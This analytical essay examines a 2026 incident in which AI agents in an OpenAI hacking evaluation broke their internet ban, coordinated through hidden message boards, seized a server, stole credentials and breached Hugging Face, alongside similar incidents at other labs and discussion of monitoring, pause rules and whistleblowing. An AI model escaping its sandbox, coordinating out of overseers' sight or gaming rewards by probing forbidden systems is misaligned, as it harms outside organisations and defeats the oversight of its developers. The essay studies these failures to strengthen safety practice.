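| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents running on an unknown model | Stopped the intrusion and announced it |
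| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, after another alert | Unusual use of the server's credentials, linked to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Stolen credentials that appeared in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

### Late May: a broken rule

OpenAI identifies the first observers only as "an internal team" and doesn't say what they specialised in or whether they told anyone. But they knew enough to raise a concern. OpenAI had forbidden these agents to use the internet, so anyone who saw them using it knew that a control had failed, whatever they thought of the message board.

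That observation would have led security engineers to ask how the agents had got out, and alignment researchers to ask why a model in training was working around its restrictions and whether the training was rewarding it for doing so. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they had no permission to use, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

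The obvious next step was to report the sighting to both groups and search the server for more notes. The first note dated from 12 May, so a search at the end of the month would have found about two weeks of notes. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone at this stage had the job of finding out why the model was behaving this way.

### 27 June: the run continues

A month later, a monitoring tool flagged an agent that was checking which parts of OpenAI's network would respond to it. The on-call staff correctly traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop.

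OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so scanning a network may have looked like a normal part of the test. As KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them "to leave the building". The message board was the clearer warning, because agents that were supposed to work alone had no reason to write to each other. Someone who designed the test might have seen this at once, but a security engineer might have considered messages between programs fairly ordinary.

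The on-call staff were responsible for the alert, but it is less clear who had the final say on what to do. They "advised", which implies that someone else could have decided differently, but OpenAI doesn't say who that was or whether that person ever heard about the board.

A reasonable next step would have been to pause the run for a few hours while someone who knew the test read what the agents were writing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pause would have cost $100,000 in wasted computing and delay, and that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. If the pause was sure to prevent a break-in, it would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in without it was above 0.5%. An engineer on call may well give too much weight to the cost of a pause, because it is immediate and falls on colleagues who are waiting for results.

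A longer look might also have revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server on the evening of 26 June. Responders did not find the unauthorised accounts until 5 July.

### 5 July: the server gets fixed

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The security response was quick and competent. Responders found the intrusion the next day, took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software.

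The leaders of the response, however, did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. At least two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board, one of them only eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the board, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published alongside the technical report.

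The responders were responsible for finding out how the agents had taken over the server, and they did, but nobody seems to have been responsible for working out what the same models would do with the next server. In *What Happened*, thezvi similarly criticizes OpenAI for patching the server but continuing to train the models that had learned to use the board. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that built a new board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed, which supports the main point of this criticism.

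Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight GMT. They had a new message board by that afternoon. A better rule would have required an explanation of the models' behaviour, as well as a working server, before tests restarted.

The explanation was available in the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access in June. Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI for this transcript, in which the agent discovers a message board. A responder who read that passage on 5 July would have known about the board before the tests resumed. Finding the passage could have been slow, because many of the transcripts the investigators studied ran to millions of tokens.

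### 16 to 20 July: two halves of one investigation

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

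On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the server, which staff linked to ExploitGym. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for several days, and a short exchange was enough to connect it. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after Hugging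 Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

### How far to trust this account

Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw comes from OpenAI. The company wrote its report after the attack, when it knew which signals had mattered, and while state officials were investigating it. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings. The report is frank in places, but it gives far more detail about the agents than about the staff. The timeline at the end lists many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the main text.

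OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, also differ on how much the company was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI says only that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account it admits a failure by saying they "should have". Neither account identifies who was at fault, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

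The independent investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost no evidence of who at OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, nearly all about the agents, and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims.

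Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

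The researchers who were running the tests are nearly absent from OpenAI's account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them. It is unknown whether any of them looked at the agents' work and saw something odd.

More evidence may come out in court. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told it to preserve documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California's allegations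 are unproven. A court could ask for three records that would answer many of the open questions: any messages the late-May team sent, the on-call log for 27 June, and the approval to restart on 7 July.

### Divided knowledge

Divided knowledge is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI states that the leaders of the July response did not know what others in the company had seen. The on-call staff of 27 June and the leaders of 5 July were both responding to security alerts about the same server, so the division was not simply between specialities. A shared record of earlier incidents on each server might have closed the gap between these two groups, if the responders had checked it before they restarted the tests, but regular meetings between security and alignment teams would not have.

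The hazard also combined facts from different fields. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The people who trained the main model had deliberately made it persistent and good at working with other agents. Infrastructure engineers knew that the shared server could reach the internet even though the agents could not. Each fact looks harmless alone, but together they meant that a persistent model with an impossible task had a way to reach the internet and a reason to look for it.

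OpenAI's later analysis found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these impossible tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. No published evidence shows that anyone had connected these facts before the attack.

The on-call staff knew about the test, the message board and the movement through the network when they advised letting the run continue, so divided knowledge does not explain the decision of 27 June.

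### Unclear decision rights

OpenAI has promised to clarify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart after a model misbehaves, and to set new rules on when to page staff. This suggests that this authority had been unclear but doesn't prove it, because companies often tighten procedures after an accident even when those procedures played no part in it.

The responders took the server offline on 5 July and began stopping tests on 19 July, and OpenAI mentions no dispute about either. They seem to have had clear enough authority to act when a machine was broken or hacked. OpenAI appears to have lacked a rule for a model misbehaving on a working machine, and a person responsible for applying it. That would explain the continued run in June and the quick restart in July, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without knowing who made those decisions.

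### Drift and diffusion of responsibility

The leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed, so they can't have become used to it the way NASA became used to burnt seals. The two cases look similar because OpenAI kept testing after one warning sign and then another.

Drift could still have affected the on-call staff in June. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem that it is constantly patching. Staff who see models cheat every week might take a message board for another case of cheating. A phrase like "known behaviour, no impact so far" in the on-call log would be good evidence of drift. Drift is the wrong explanation if the log shows that nobody had seen anything like it before.

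Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the June decision well, because the on-call staff had a specific duty to respond and did investigate. It could explain what happened in late May, if several members of the team each assumed that someone else had told security. OpenAI's account is also compatible with the team having reported what it saw and received no reply, in which case whoever received the report would be at fault.

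### Pressure to finish the tests

Two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring, and the executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. This reply is the best evidence of pressure.

OpenAI's own account shows that the employees were right about the monitoring. By July, the company was using AI monitors to read the models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the attack, when it already knew what the monitors needed to catch. Even so, many of the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, so a monitor would not have needed to be very sophisticated to detect them.

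Pressure is therefore a good explanation for why nobody was watching the agents' reasoning, but a weaker one for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. A restart after two days could mean that managers were in a hurry, or that the responders believed they had fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether the main model had a release date to meet. In July OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", but in August it described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The July wording may have been careless. If the August description is right, any pressure came from the wider testing programme and not from that model's launch.

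### Novelty

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The agents used previously unknown software flaws. It would be unreasonable to blame an engineer on call in June for failing to predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company.

But the engineer did not need to predict that. Someone at OpenAI had already thought internet access risky enough to forbid, and agents had been getting it since May. There had also been a public warning in April, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a restricted test environment and reached the internet, and that the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email (Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026)). The researchers had told the model to try to escape,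 so the test showed that a model could escape, but not that one would do so unasked.

The novelty of the behaviour may have led staff to underestimate how serious the problem would become, but it doesn't explain why nobody followed up a plain breach of the rules. By 27 June, some people at the company had already seen the behaviour, though it was still new to others.

### How Anthropic and Meta learned of their own incidents

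Nobody at Anthropic noticed that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, when staff found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April.

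An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did, and neither company knew. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. Anthropic later raised its count to four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, and agreed to an investigation by METR with wide access to its transcripts.

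OpenAI's staff noticed the problem early, but no effective action followed. At Anthropic, nobody read the evidence for up to three months, although in all four runs of one incident Claude had recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real. Once people looked, they found the incidents in about a day. Anthropic also stopped its tests on suspicion alone, which OpenAI's on-call staff had not done in June. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because by late July everyone in the industry knew what such a signal could mean.

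Meta's incident became public on 6 August, when The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). According to CTV News, Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

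At least three developers therefore had incidents in tests involving the same outside company. If anyone had noticed the first of Anthropic's incidents in April and told Irregular, the company could have checked the environments it was running for other developers.

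## Escalating a concern inside and outside the company

An engineer who sees something odd in a test has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell, and whether to stop the test in the meantime. OpenAI's on-call staff faced the last choice on 27 June, when they let the ExploitGym run continue. Stopping tests too rarely is dangerous, but stopping every test that looks odd would make it hard to finish any.

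### When to ask and when to stop

One way to decide is to compare two costs. If p is the probability of serious harm, L is the cost of that harm, and C is the cost of a pause that would prevent it, then pausing is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

For the June run, with invented costs of $100,000 for a pause and $20 million for a break-in, that threshold was 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The threshold depends on whose costs the engineer counts. If the developer expects to pay $2 million of the $20 million, and the company its agents break into bears the rest, a purely selfish developer won't pause until the chance of a break-in reaches 5%.

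Asking for help is much cheaper than pausing, so it should take much less to justify it. Suppose that waking a specialist costs $500, and that the specialist can always tell whether the danger is real. If the engineer lets the test run without asking, the average cost is pL. If the engineer asks, the company pays $500, plus the cost of the pause when the danger is real. Asking is cheaper when

p > 500 / (20,000,000 − 100,000), or about 1 in 40,000.

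On these invented figures, the probability that a concern is real can be 200 times lower for escalating it than for stopping the test. Specialists make mistakes, which narrows the gap, but an engineer should still tell someone long before feeling fairly sure that the concern is real.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

Automatic monitors flag far more concerns than people do, and most of these flags are false because dangerous events are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 events, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 4,995 of its 5,085 flags will be false.

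| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are real, which is less than 2%. A responder who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 98% of the time.

An alert that is usually false can still be worth acting on. A 1.8% chance of a $20 million break-in is well above the 0.5% threshold, so in theory the company should pause after every alert. But that would mean pausing for one event in 20, and somebody would soon turn the monitor off.

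A second check makes the remaining alerts more likely to be real. If another monitor with the same accuracy checks only the flagged events, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, 81 real alerts and about 250 false ones remain. About a quarter of the alerts are then real, but the two monitors together miss 19 serious events, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone.

OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. That is a large expense, and whether the monitoring works depends partly on what share of the alerts that reach a person are real.

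### Who can stop work on an aircraft carrier

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Their best-known example was the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart, close to fuel, weapons and a mostly young, constantly changing crew.

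In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described who makes decisions during flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but when flying gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if they see a danger. The Navy doesn't punish sailors who turn out to be wrong, and officers often praise them in public when they are right.

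In a story that writers on safety often repeat, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent aircraft already in the air to bases on land while they searched for it. The next day the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony.

Kroll and colleagues list other habits that researchers have found in such organisations, including investigating small irregularities and sharing safety work widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. They add that a junior can override a senior only if the organisation has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise people have to argue each case from the beginning, usually with a deadline approaching.

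### Perrow's and Sagan's doubts

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Faults combine in ways nobody predicted, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Giving authority to the people on the spot makes sense when faults are unpredictable, because they have the best chance of working out what is happening. But when failures spread fast there is no time for discussion, which is a reason for central control and rehearsed responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both at once. Researchers who admire how aircraft carriers are run reply that a crew comes close, by changing who makes the decisions as the pace changes.

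Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses, although the military looked like a high-reliability organisation because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin. Pilots there believed that war had begun and headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters, but an officer stopped them in time.

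The military's good record had therefore depended partly on luck, and in this case a safety alarm had created the danger. Sagan also found that the military learned less from its near misses than it could have, because people who feared blame played them down. A further weakness of the carrier research is that the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they may have missed others that had the same habits but still had accidents.

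Frontier developers share some of the advantages of aircraft carriers. They can stop a test quickly and run it again later, much as a pilot can abandon a landing and try again, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. A pause therefore causes little disruption, at least until an agent gets into someone else's systems. Rapid hiring need not undermine safety either, because carriers cope with changing crews by training people constantly.

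AI developers can fairly easily copy the right of sailors on an aircraft carrier to halt work, but it will take longer to develop the sailors' trained sense of when to use it. A carrier crew repeats the same task thousands of times, and everyone on deck can recognise a jet that is coming in badly. Staff at an AI company are often watching a model that nobody has seen before, and they may disagree about whether its behaviour is dangerous at all. AI companies also have competitors that could release a model first and take their customers, a pressure that carrier captains don't face.

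### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that gives on-call staff less discretion. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite standard on the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they had to prove that the seals would fail. The rule is also the kind of advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend, although "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause".

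The rule would probably have helped on 19 July, when agents stole OpenAI's secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, while the tests were still running. If the alert had paged responders immediately and they had still been unsure half an hour later, they would have paused the tests about two hours before the theft.

It is harder to say whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. Because the test asked models to hack, the on-call staff might have treated the alert as a false alarm and let the run continue. The rule works only if staff know what counts as a real problem, and OpenAI was still defining that in August.

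| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paging staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In use |
| An expected pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem in 30 minutes | In use |
| A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity | In development |
| A list of the teams that must join a response | Planned |
| Rules on who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Planned |
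| Ending a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Stopping every test of one kind across the company | In development |

The draft list of behaviours included unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. Staff had seen both by 27 June, so the finished list could matter more than the 30-minute limit.

In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. A run without it would stop by default, even if nobody had objected. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. The tool sounds like the company-wide control OpenAI had planned in August.

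Nine days later, OpenAI described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

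The 35-second stop wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because nobody gave the instruction. The automatic stop might have helped, since it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and agents had been reaching the internet since May.

OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes accept an expensive delay. In the summer it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. But executives made that decision after a widely known attack. The new rules face a harder test when an engineer has to stop a costly run at night over an alert that is probably false.

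### Channels for people who disagree

A pager is for emergencies, so it doesn't help a researcher who thinks the company's tests are too weak or whose manager has already rejected their concern.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud, from AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards on a model. The company prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

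The review mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. This would help the evaluation lead in the toxic gas case, whose caveat about English never reached the release committee. It would be less help to someone in Alex Turner's position if the people in charge had understood the objection and disagreed. People who report misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days, but OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

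AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. Its main criticisms were that the policy stated no way for staff to appeal and left unclear how independent Compliance was from executives. At the time, in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that the published rules for the anonymous channel cover only that policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, the company expanded its reporting channels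 in early 2026 and let employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches.

Informal inquiries are a good idea, because many people at AI companies doubt their own judgement about what is serious. But a channel for reporting breaches covers only what the policy requires. If Anthropic removed a safeguard from the policy, an employee who thought the change reckless would have no breach to report and would have to use the forum.

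OpenAI added another route in September 2026, when it disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can now propose that the company make an incident public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which typically involve other companies, take longer. An employee whose proposal is overruled can go to senior leadership.

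This comes closer to a right of appeal than anything in the January policy, but it applies to publishing an incident, and an employee can't use it to stop a test. The deadlines are a big improvement, since the earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

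A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two of its advisory groups. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied with a public statement and an internal memo (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The two sides agree that the dismissals happened and that the reason OpenAI gave publicly was the mishandling of sensitive information. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said publicly that it agreed with these recommendations, but the rest is in dispute.

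| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They acted in good faith and within the norms of the time | They broke clear policies, more than once |
| Was contact with METR the reason? | Korbak says a manager told him so, and put nothing in writing | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Did the company punish them for their views? | Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

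All three deny leaking material for a news article about the Astra model. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to revoke that access before she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she told the executive about within minutes. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons.

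An outsider can't tell from this who is right, and each side may be partly right. A company can dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. An investigator would need to see the written rules in force at the time, the messages that OpenAI objected to, and a record of how the company treated similar breaches by people outside the safety teams.

The case exposes a gap in OpenAI's policy, whoever is right about the dismissals. The January policy protects employees who report a concern to a public authority, such as a regulator or Congress, and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. METR is a private organisation, so an employee needs the company's permission to talk to it. Korbak and his co-authors write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. An employee in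 that position could easily say too much without knowing it.

The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written limits would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that a dismissal was fair. Until staff know what the three dismissed employees did wrong, cautious people may avoid everything the three were known for, including long conversations with evaluators. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but it could still publish the rule.

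### Speaking together

A fault that many people know about can go unreported because each expects someone else to speak. But large numbers can also encourage people to join a protest. Suppose executives are willing to dismiss five people who sign a critical letter, and choose them at random. Each signatory has a 50% chance of dismissal if ten people sign, but only 0.5% if 1,000 do. A long list of names also shows anxious employees that colleagues share their worry.

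The first people to sign an open letter take the greatest risk. Organisers can reduce it by collecting names privately and publishing the letter only when they have several hundred.

Some evidence suggests that escalating concerns can work for researchers at frontier developers. In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak et al. report that 394 of them were from OpenAI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to support AI safety bills in Illinois and California. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices,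 several people who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

The researchers may be taking too much credit. OpenAI told Axios that its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI. The Google employees who signed a letter against the Pentagon agreement didn't get it reversed. Elite researchers can also speak out at less risk because they are so hard to replace, and some are paid hundreds of millions of dollars. Speaking out as a group gives much less protection to a contractor who labels data.

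Some employees still voiced concerns after the October dismissals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt its own interests. Mills doesn't name her sources, so the article is evidence of widespread worry but can't show that people felt safe expressing it openly.

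Collective action works best for broad demands that people can discuss publicly, such as slower development. It is badly suited to a problem like monitoring being off in one test environment, because a letter signed by 1,000 people would reveal the weakness to attackers. Someone still has to report that problem privately.

### Reporting to governments

Laws give employees a way to raise concerns outside the company and require companies to report the worst incidents. The main rules for frontier developers differ in whom they protect and how quickly companies must report.

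| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties for these models from August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Company's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who work on the most serious risks | None of its own; the state's general labour law applies | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others |

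SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. This should make reporting seem less futile, because someone has to tell the employee what became of the report. In AIWI's assessment, OpenAI's January policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, although the company may provide them anyway.

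SB 53's whistleblower section is weak because it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees often discover hazards. An infrastructure engineer who finds a model somewhere it shouldn't be may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. AIWI notes that OpenAI seems to let all its employees use the anonymous channel, which avoids part of the problem.

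In the United States, an employee who reports a concern only to a manager can have little protection. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, an important federal law, shields whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. European law is broader. It even protects people who go to the press in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

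AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not by itself show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If 95% of whistleblowers tell their employer first, they would make up about 95% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI's advice to consult a lawyer before raising anything serious is still sensible.

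Keeping incident reports secret makes companies more willing to file them, but it limits how much others learn. California keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. If a supplier's faulty test environment caused an incident at one developer, a rival that used the same supplier might not hear about it for months.

Much of what worries researchers falls outside the legal definitions. California's definitions mainly cover deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. OpenAI's agents also filled a German wiki, which the company later confirmed. The European code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure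 framework within weeks*.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* attributes that claim to two anonymous sources and quotes OpenAI's denial that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI introduced voluntary disclosure deadlines. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it checks whether the law requires it to report each safety incident, so an incident can still go unreported to the authorities if the law defines incidents narrowly.

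### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can hear about a problem long before a regulator does. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators more access. Korbak and his co-authors describe what was promised as ongoing access like an employee's.

Such an evaluator could read the original test records instead of a summary, and has no shares in the company and no promotion to lose. Employees might also find it easier to ask an evaluator at the next desk whether a strange result is worth reporting than to fill in a form. AIWI offers a more limited version through its Third Opinion service, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. However, the experts can't look at the logs, so their advice depends on how well the question describes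 the problem.

Evaluators agree to secrecy in exchange for access. The developer usually decides what they may see and publish, as OpenAI did when it set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator who finds a danger that affects other companies may have no right to warn them, and one who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften criticism. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissal of the man who had been its main technical contact. It may not have known enough to comment, but employees who talk to evaluators can't count on the evaluators being able to defend them.

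The contract therefore needs to cover what happens when the company ignores a warning. It could let the evaluator write directly to the board's safety committee, require an answer within a fixed number of days, and allow the evaluator to tell a named regulator if none comes. Anthropic has part of such an arrangement, if AIWI is right that its rules let evaluation partners use the channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. Without terms like these, an embedded evaluator can do little more than the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, and the company can release the model despite the warning.
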